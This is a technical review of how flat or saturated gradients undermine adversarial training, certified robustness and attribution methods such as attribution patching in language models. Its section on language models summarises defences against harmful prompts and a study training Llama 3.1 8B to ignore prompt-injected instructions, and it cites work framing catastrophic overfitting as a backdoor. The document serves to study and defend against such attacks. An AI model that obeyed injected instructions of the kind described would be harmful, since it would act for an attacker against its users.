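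Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters can collapse in this way. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deeper networks.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches in a similar run. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step attack directions had declined over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, so there was some warning, but less than one epoch of it.

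Pan also found a flat region in the weights. He measured the model at points on the straight line between the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights, which was still robust. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the line, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. The loss was sharply curved as a function of the image but almost flat as a function of the weights along this line, so training had no gradient to pull the weights back.

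*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interprets the collapse as a weak form of backdoor, in which the one-step perturbations act as triggers that reveal an image's class. This would explain why accuracy under attack can exceed accuracy on clean images.

Wong and colleagues suggested a check that takes little compute. After each epoch, they run a five-step attack on one batch of training images and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early prevented the collapse of the network that had started from unaltered images, but that network reached only 38.9% accuracy under PGD and 71.1% on clean images. The attack used in the check must also be strong enough to reveal a collapse. In Pan's collapsed run, accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps rose to 86%.

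### Straightening the gradient or adding noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

Here η is random noise within the allowed range and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, so it encourages a loss that a single gradient step can follow. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, whereas random starts failed at 10/255. But it made training about three times slower, because computing how the penalty changes with the weights requires differentiating a gradient.

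de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got similar results more cheaply. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a one-step attack from the noisy image, and does not clip the result back to within ε of the original. It matched or beat GradAlign at about a third of the cost.

Researchers disagree about why noise helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start works only because it makes the perturbation smaller on average, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. They showed that shrinking the step to 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with a random start. But N-FGSM avoids collapse with larger perturbations than the random-start method uses, so size can't be the whole explanation. De Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise left the loss surface about as smooth as GradAlign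 did, without an explicit penalty.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same network and settings. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the unaltered image | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| One step from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
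| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET (2025) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| Multi-step with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The first row is well above zero because the benchmark keeps the weights that did best against a ten-step attack during training, and these usually come from before any collapse. The best one-step methods now nearly match multi-step training in robustness, but GradAlign scales poorly. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, it took ten hours, longer than multi-step training, and produced a less robust model than N-FGSM, which took a little over two hours.

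Pan's own fix resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack drops more than 8 percentage points below its best. He tested it on a one-step method that collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with the reset. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch. The running average had deteriorated by then, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Another run, which had no reset, lost its robustness on test images while accuracy on the ten-step check stayed high.

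### Interval bounds

Multi-step attacks also follow local slopes and can miss adversarial examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after a 200-step attack with ten random restarts. An exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a two.

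Interval bound propagation avoids the search by computing, one layer at a time, a range that must contain each neuron's value for every allowed input. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing function such as ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the input range gives the output range.

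Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(−x − 0.5), lead = 1 − 3h₁ − h₂

The lead is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so a negative lead is an error. At x = 0 both neurons are off, the lead is 1 and the gradient is zero. An attacker who can change x by up to 1 can cause an error by setting x = 1, where h₁ = 0.5 and the lead is −0.5. A gradient attack starting at 0 never moves, however many steps it takes. If it starts at a random point instead, it succeeds only when that point is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

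The interval calculation takes four steps:

1. The input lies between −1 and 1.
2. Before the ReLU, each neuron's value lies between −1.5 and 0.5.
3. After the ReLU, it lies between 0 and 0.5.
4. The lead is therefore at least 1 − 3(0.5) − 0.5 = −1.

The bound covers x = 1 even though no gradient leads there. It is also too pessimistic, because it assumes both neurons are on together, which no input can cause. With changes of up to 0.8, the true worst lead is 0.1, so the classifier is safe, but the bound is −0.2 and cannot show this. With changes of up to 0.7, the bound is 0.2, which proves that no allowed input causes an error.

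Training can use the bound as its loss. In the example with changes of up to 1, h₁ is off at x = 0, so the ordinary gradient for the weight 3 is zero. But the bound rises by 0.5 for each unit the weight falls, so training on the bound reduces the weight.

### What the guarantee costs

Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as two passes through the network, so Gowal and colleagues could train faster than with seven-step PGD. They found that they had to raise ε gradually from 0. Networks trained this way adapt so that the bounds become tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.6% of test images, compared with 32.0% for a much slower exact method.

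Accuracy fell sharply on harder tasks. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, an ordinary network classified 51% of clean images correctly, an adversarially trained one 48%, and the interval-trained one 16%. The interval bounds certified only 6%.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that training on bounds closer to the true range consistently gives worse results than training on loose intervals. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training loss more discontinuous and harder to optimize. Current methods instead mix the interval loss with the loss from an attack. The interval loss can only overestimate the worst case, while the attack loss can only underestimate it because an attack finds just one bad input. The mixture recovers some accuracy but is not a guaranteed bound,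 so a separate verifier has to check the finished network.

These mixtures are not always the best choice. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared methods at different trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. In one setting, plain interval training gave the strongest guarantees for networks with high clean accuracy, but mixed methods did best when certified accuracy was the priority. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, mixed methods gave all the best trade-offs.

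### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also provide a guarantee, and without any access to the network's internals. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. According to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that this answer cannot change within a certain Euclidean distance of the image. In the form given in *Position* (2025), that distance is

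r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, p₁ is a lower confidence bound on the top class's share of the answers, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by 1.74, well outside that radius.

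The formula holds whether the original classifier is flat, stepped or sharply curved, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the original classifier may still fail on an image inside the radius.

Certifying a large radius takes many samples. Suppose σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies of an input get the same label. At 99.9% confidence, we can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, so the largest radius we can certify is about 1.9. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that smoothing usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input, but that it works on large networks that most formal verification methods cannot handle.

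More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) says that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly unless the original classifier was trained on noisy images. Smoothing also has a small chance, usually kept below 0.1%, of certifying an image that is not safe, which *LipNeXt* (2026) calls unacceptable for security-critical uses. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast the network's output can change anywhere, which gives a guarantee without sampling, and scales this approach to models with billions of parameters.

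### Language models and continuous perturbations

Adversarial training is harder for language models because searching for a harmful prompt token by token is too slow to repeat at every training step. Continuous adversarial training instead perturbs the token embeddings, or activations further inside the model. Since the perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to real text, robustness to them is useful only if it carries over to prompts that someone could type.

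Some of the robustness gained by training on embedding perturbations carries over to text attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that a 2024 method by Xhonneux and colleagues considerably improves robustness to text attacks, using orders of magnitude less compute than training on such attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: in a simplified transformer with no softmax, an upper bound on the model's error under attacks on its original inputs falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. This supports some transfer, but doesn't show how much to expect in a full-size model.

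*MixAT* (2025) found that models trained on perturbed embeddings or internal activations remained vulnerable to stronger text attacks. A small perturbation stays close to the original prompt in embedding space, while a real attacker can rewrite the whole prompt and end up far from it. *MixAT* therefore starts with adversarial text and adds continuous perturbations to it, which covers more of the space. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this combined training takes about as long as purely continuous training.

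*SecPO* (2026) compared continuous training with training on ordinary text as defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to prefer responses that ignore the injected instructions. In the continuous versions, each training example contained ten embedding vectors that an attack optimized during training. Six continuous configurations, which varied the vectors' position and the amount of optimization, had final attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on a fixed set of text attacks.

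This result is compatible with the earlier successes, because continuous training can improve on a model with no adversarial training and still offer nothing beyond a good collection of text attacks. The comparison covers one model and one training method, and a baseline of 1.8% leaves little room for improvement. Still, the result means that a low loss on perturbed embeddings is weak evidence of robustness to text, and that evaluations need real text attacks.

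Guarantees for text are less developed. Researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to cover limited changes in wording, but *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of this work concerns conventional models such as sentence classifiers, and that certifying large generative models remains comparatively unexplored.

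## Attribution in language models with saturated attention

Researchers also use gradients to estimate how much each part of the input, or each component inside the model, contributed to an answer the model gave. Here a flat region causes these methods to miss a contribution rather than an attack.

### Saturation and redundancy in two small functions

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score for x is also zero, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

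Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, corrects this error by averaging the slope along the straight line from a baseline input b to x:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output.

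Setting x to 0 and rerunning the function would have given the same answer, but this kind of finite intervention can fail when there are two inputs. For example, both gradients of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) are zero at (1, 1). The inputs are redundant, so setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, and removing one input at a time also gives both a score of zero. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each input 0.5, since both slopes are 1 for the first half of the path. That split depends on the path, though, and raising x₁ before x₂ would give x₁ all the credit.

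Removing both inputs together would also show that they matter, but a thousand components form 499,500 pairs and even more groups of three or more.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, gets similar answers from a single backward pass. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and replaces the unit's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the first example, moving x from 0 to 2 takes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, where the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Passing this ratio backward gives x an attribution of 1. In the second example, DeepLIFT gives each input an attribution of 0.5.

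### From activation patching to attribution patching

To find which internal components produced an answer, researchers often use activation patching, a finite intervention that swaps activations between two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use it in this form:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as one that names the city Barcelona and leaves the country for the model to fill in.
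2. Run it on a noise prompt that names Beijing instead, and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the noise prompt.
4. Record how much a chosen metric changes, such as the log probability of "Spain".

A component can be as small as one neuron at one token position, and each component requires its own run of the model. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion components of this size.

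Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects together. Let F(a) be the metric as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the model responding as usual. If δ is the activation on the noise prompt minus the activation on the clean prompt, activation patching measures F(a + δ) − F(a). The first-order estimate of this difference is

δ · ∇F(a)

Two forward passes give δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The product of a component's δ and its gradient estimates the effect of patching that component alone, so even a perfect estimate would give redundant components a score of zero.

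Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter: they rank components by the absolute size of the estimate, then patch the top ones to measure their real effects. Patching exposes overestimated components, but an underestimated one may rank too low to be patched, so their work concentrates on false negatives.

The choice of metric can create a flat region. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that attribution patching fails with the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence can't be negative and is zero on the clean run, so the clean run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues instead used metrics such as the difference between two logits.

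### One saturated attention weight

Attention heads move information between token positions in a transformer. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives the score for that key's position. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values.

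Suppose a head can read two tokens, and the first token's score is 8 higher than the second's. The first token's attention weight is then 0.9997. If patching the query reduces the score difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of about −0.50. But when the difference is 8, the slope of the weight with respect to the difference is only 0.000335, so the gradient predicts a change of about −0.003. If the metric rises by 6 for each unit of weight, the true effect is −3.0 and attribution patching estimates −0.016.

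Exchanging the prompts makes the gradient estimate too large. The slope at a lead of 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is that raising the lead by 8 increases the weight by 2. The true increase is 0.50, and a weight can never exceed 1.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in Pythia-12B, an open research model with 12 billion parameters. For the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, they patched each query, key, value and head output at each position, and compared their rankings by true and estimated effect. Many queries and keys with large true effects ranked low by estimated effect. Patching many of these substantially changed an attention weight, as expected if attention was saturated.

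Their correction runs the softmax again with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. For a query, the estimate is

Σₖ (patched weightₖ − clean weightₖ) · ∂L/∂weightₖ

where L is the metric and k runs over the positions the head can read. In the two-token example, this gives −3.0, as it should.

Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Combining the noise prompt's queries with the clean prompt's keys takes about as long as the model's ordinary attention step. Patching keys one by one would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but changing one key's score scales all the other weights by the same factor, so the time grows only with the square of the length.

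The correction still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights, and it does not help with saturated units outside attention. Kramár and colleagues describe a similar correction for estimating the connection between a component and a neuron, which predicts the neuron's input linearly and then applies the true activation function.

### Effects that cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component even when no gradient along the way is small. A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream (the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output), and indirectly, by changing what later layers add. These two effects can have opposite signs and offset each other.

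Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect, which passes through layer 5 of a ten-layer model, is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer with the gradient through that layer blocked. In the example, blocking layer 5 gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight layers gives 0.01. GradDrop adds the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 0.12.

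The paper highlights three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching badly underestimated and GradDrop moved up the ranking. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why attribution patching missed it.

AtP* is attribution patching with both corrections:

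| Method | Computation per pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Softmax correction | Adds less than two forward passes |
| GradDrop | Adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that with reuse |

Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. GradDrop helps less with averages over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. For averages, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less sure that any of these estimates work for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

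### Bounding what the estimates missed

AtP* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues also developed a statistical test for the ones it leaves out:

1. Set aside the components that AtP* ranks highest, for example the top 1,024.
2. Choose a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability such as 1%. Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect. Repeat many times.
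3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
4. Find the smallest threshold θ at which a t-test rejects, for every remaining component, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or more.

The test produces a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no remaining component has an effect above θ". In one trial with a large false negative, the bound settled near its size fairly early, while in another trial with none, the bound kept falling as the number of samples grew. For an average over many prompts, the test takes far less computation than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

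The test assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up, which is false when components are redundant. Suppose patching either of two components alone changes nothing, but patching both lowers the metric by 1. If each is in 1% of the subsets, the averages in step 3 differ by only 0.01. The bound on each component's separate effect may be correct, but it would not reveal that the pair matters.

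This kind of redundancy can also arise during the intervention, because later components sometimes compensate for a patched one. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce false negatives that their comparison doesn't count, since they treat activation patching results as the ground truth.

### Useful rankings from inaccurate estimates

Kramár and colleagues measured how well the estimates rank components, but not how close the estimates are to the actual effect sizes. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and actual effect sizes for connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

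To see why, they chose one connection whose effect was badly overestimated and moved its activation gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one. The metric rose steeply at first and then leveled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change. Other outliers followed the same pattern. This resembles the two-token example with the prompts swapped, in which the path starts on the steep part of the curve and ends on the flat part.

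The estimates were still useful for finding circuits, which are subnetworks responsible for a particular task. Syed and colleagues compared them with ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching, by testing both against circuits that researchers had identified by hand. Attribution patching did best on two of three tasks, and ACDC on the third. The hand-identified circuits are an imperfect standard, but the result suggests that a method can sort connections well while misjudging how much each one matters. Running ACDC on the connections that attribution patching had kept improved the results.

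### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. Each type of layer has its own rule, and several rules treat part of the calculation as a constant. The rule for layer normalization, which rescales activations, holds the scaling factor constant. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that computes x · Φ(x), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and its rule holds Φ(x) constant. The coefficient for a GELU unit is therefore its output divided by its input, the same ratio DeepLIFT would use with a reference of zero.

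The test used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, a standard task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name. For the outputs of the MLP layers (the layers between attention layers) in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. Relevance patching also matched activation patching much more closely than attribution patching did in the residual stream.

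Gains for attention outputs were smaller. The rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, which would make the method unsuitable for finding important queries and keys. A query affects its own head's output only through those weights, so the query in the two-token example would get a score of exactly zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test queries and keys separately.

Relevance patching therefore corrects errors from normalization and activation functions, but not the false negatives that the softmax correction addresses. Inactive units also remain hard to detect. At an input of x = −5, Φ(x) is about 0.0000003, so a GELU unit still passes back almost no signal.

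### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. The error of attribution patching is

F(a + δ) − F(a) − δ · ∇F(a) = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Software can compute Hδ with one extra backward pass and without building the matrix. But δ differs between components, so each component needs its own calculation, and the method loses the economy of one backward pass for everything.

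The single correction fails when the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
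|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |

Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on the larger models. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. Every method left most of the error on the factual tasks. Integrating along a component's patch would recover its effect exactly with enough steps, so the remaining 41% on Gemma suggests that the metric changes along the path in ways that ten steps miss.

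Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to detect unreliable estimates. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and treat a large ratio as a sign that the estimate is unreliable. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

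In the two-token example, the ratio is about 4, so the check would flag the estimate. But one correction changes the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.013, because the curve's second derivative, like its slope, is tiny at a lead of 8. With five steps the estimate is −0.48, close to the true −0.50, because the later steps start on the steep part of the curve.

An exactly flat region is harder to correct. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so a single correction adds nothing. Zhang and Wang's selective procedure would flag the zero estimate as unreliable, but correcting it would require a step that starts beyond the bend, where x < 1.

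Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature of the whole path to the output, and corrections based on the neuron's curvature made the estimates much worse. This doesn't contradict the results of Kramár and colleagues, because Zhang and Wang tested attention heads and MLP components, not separate queries and keys, which feed straight into the softmax.

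### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) uses activation patching on a small sample of components to calculate how far to shift the estimates for the rest. This is possible because the paper found that, on a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign.

On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, the procedure is as follows:

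1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons chosen at random from each group.
3. Find the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to the estimate of every neuron that hasn't been patched.
4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest original estimates and use their measured effects.

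Zhang and colleagues compared this with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The new method's average error was 17% lower on indirect objects, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. The random sample mattered because when they calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, error was higher than with no shift in eight of nine settings.

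They also compared several methods on 30 prompts per task. The errors below are totals over a layer, as a percentage of the total true effect. The times are for the indirect-object task.

| Method | Indirect object | Subject-verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 0.91% | 2.6 |
| AtP*, then patching | 1.29% | 0.90% | 3.5 |
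| Second-order correction, five steps | 1.31% | 0.93% | 169 |
| Shift from a random sample | 0.95% | 0.72% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction took longer for 256 neurons than activation patching did for all 14,336. Attribution patching was already accurate here, so the correction reduced a small error by 17% to 26%. The comparison includes only MLP neurons, so it provides little evidence about saturated attention.

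Shifting the estimates for all unpatched neurons by the same amount can't reveal an individual neuron that attribution patching has missed. A neuron with a large effect and an estimate near zero will still be missed unless it happens to be in the random sample, and each neuron has only a 64 in 14,336 chance of that, or about 0.4%. In these experiments both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so there were probably few such cases.

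Zhang and colleagues also corrected estimates of average effects over many prompts. If a component's error recurs across prompts, its average error on a few calibration prompts can correct its estimated average effect on new prompts without further patching. For attention heads in two Qwen models from Alibaba, this reduced the error of average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79% relative to uncorrected estimates. They project that, in the settings where calibration helps, it saves more computation than it uses after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

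But the same correction increased error by 52% for indirect objects on one of the models and gave no clear gain for subject-verb agreement. A correction reduces a component's error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The correction can fail this condition because calibration measures the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, and their errors on that prompt may not be typical of their errors on others.

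That choice also leaves false negatives uncorrected. On factual completion, the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. A head whose estimate stays near zero on every calibration prompt would never be measured, and its average would keep the original error.

### Learned interventions and attention that stays low

Activation patching can also produce effects too large to attribute to the model's normal computation if an optimizer chooses what to patch. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (November 2026) studied distributed alignment search. This method learns one direction in a model's activation space, then copies only the part of an activation along that direction from one input to another. The usual training objective rewards the direction for making the model give the first input's answer.

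Copying only the learned part of an activation often changes the output more than copying the whole activation. Researchers have taken a larger effect as evidence that a direction isolates a concept well. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest of the activation changes the output in the opposite direction.

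Attention offers one way for this to happen. A softmax is flat where a weight is close to 0 as well as where it is close to 1. Let s be the gradient of one token's attention score with respect to the activation, and Δ the difference between the activations on the two inputs. Copying the whole activation changes the score by s · Δ, to first order. Copying only the part along a unit vector d changes it by

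(s · d)(d · Δ)

If s and Δ are perpendicular, copying everything leaves the score unchanged, but copying only the component along a learned direction halfway between them raises it by half the product of their lengths. Suppose that product is 20 and the token's weight is 0.0003, which corresponds to a score 8 below the level needed for a weight of one half. Copying along the learned direction then raises the score by 10 and the weight to 0.88.

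In the earlier two-token example, the gradient missed a change in attention that the noise prompt produces. In this example, the other input's activation leaves the head's attention low, so an estimate of zero effect through that head would be correct. The large effect comes from an activation that neither input produces.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with copying the whole activation at 18,221 combinations of layer and text region, in six models with up to a billion parameters. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying at 16,489 of them. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total excess effect of the learned directions over copying, and 10% of the total effect of copying. In one sentiment example, the learned direction at a verb produced 86% of the change that replacing the entire input would produce, while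 copying the whole activation produced 9%. Holding attention fixed reduced the learned direction's effect to 9%.

Most of the excess depends on the training objective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole activation, the directions' effects ended up close to it. They recommend reporting the two effects side by side and repeating the learned intervention with attention held fixed.

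Their comparison also includes a limited check for redundancy. For each region, they measured the effect of copying its activation alone and the extra effect of copying it together with one other region in the same layer, then used whichever was larger on the training examples. In the min(x₁ + x₂, 1) example, this would show that both inputs matter. Where they used a second region, it raised the measured effect by a median of 0.2% of the total effect of changing the input, so redundancy between two regions was probably minor in these tasks. The check doesn't cover redundancy between attention heads, between layers, or among three or more regions.

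## Dead units in language models and sparse autoencoders

An attribution method can recover the effect of a saturated attention weight by rerunning the softmax with a different query. A unit that outputs zero on both prompts is harder to assess, because attribution patching and activation patching both score an unchanged activation as zero.

A unit that never fires on an audit set may still fire on other inputs. An auditor can safely ignore it only if no possible input would make it fire, and running the model on more data cannot establish that. Suppose a unit fires at random on one token in 100 million. It has an 82% chance of staying silent through 20 million tokens, but it would fire about ten times a day in a service that processes a billion tokens daily. If a unit never fires in N independently drawn tokens, we can say with 95% confidence only that its firing rate on similar text is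 below about 3/N. That bound doesn't apply to text written to make the unit fire.

A unit's weights and bias are sometimes enough to prove that it can never fire. Many transformers rescale the vector that enters an MLP layer so that its length is about √d, where d is the number of entries. If d is 4,096, the length is 64. A ReLU unit whose weights have length 0.5 (after absorbing the layer's learned scaling) and whose bias is b can then receive an input of at most 32 + b. If b = −40, the unit can never fire. If b = −10, the bound is positive, but the unit may still never fire, because there may be no text that produces a vector that activates it.

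### Dead neurons in language models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, Reddit posts and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

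Voita and colleagues could not tell whether these neurons were incapable of firing or responded to patterns too rare to appear in the data. The live neurons nearby make the second explanation plausible for at least some of them. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each detected one to five tokens, usually variants of a single word. A neuron that detected only a very rare word would look dead. Some neurons fired only at the first few positions in a text, so an audit that skipped the start of each document would count them as dead too.

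*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that a neuron silent on all 8,192 tokens in a batch can fire again later in training. But by step 50,000 of a million-step run, the model had effectively dropped its unused neurons.

Smooth activation functions make exact zeros much rarer. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from scratch with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. They performed very similarly, but GELU and SiLU produced far fewer zeros. The gradients of smooth functions can still give poor estimates of the effect of large changes. SiLU, which computes x · sigmoid(x), has a slope of −0.0004 at x = −10. Raising x from −10 to 5 increases the output by about 5, but the first-order estimate is a decrease of 0.006.

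Many recent models use gated layers, in which a neuron computes SiLU(g) · u from two different weighted sums, g and u, of the same input. This creates another flat point where g and u are both zero. The slope with respect to each is zero there, and changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, but raising both to 3 gives an output of 8.6.

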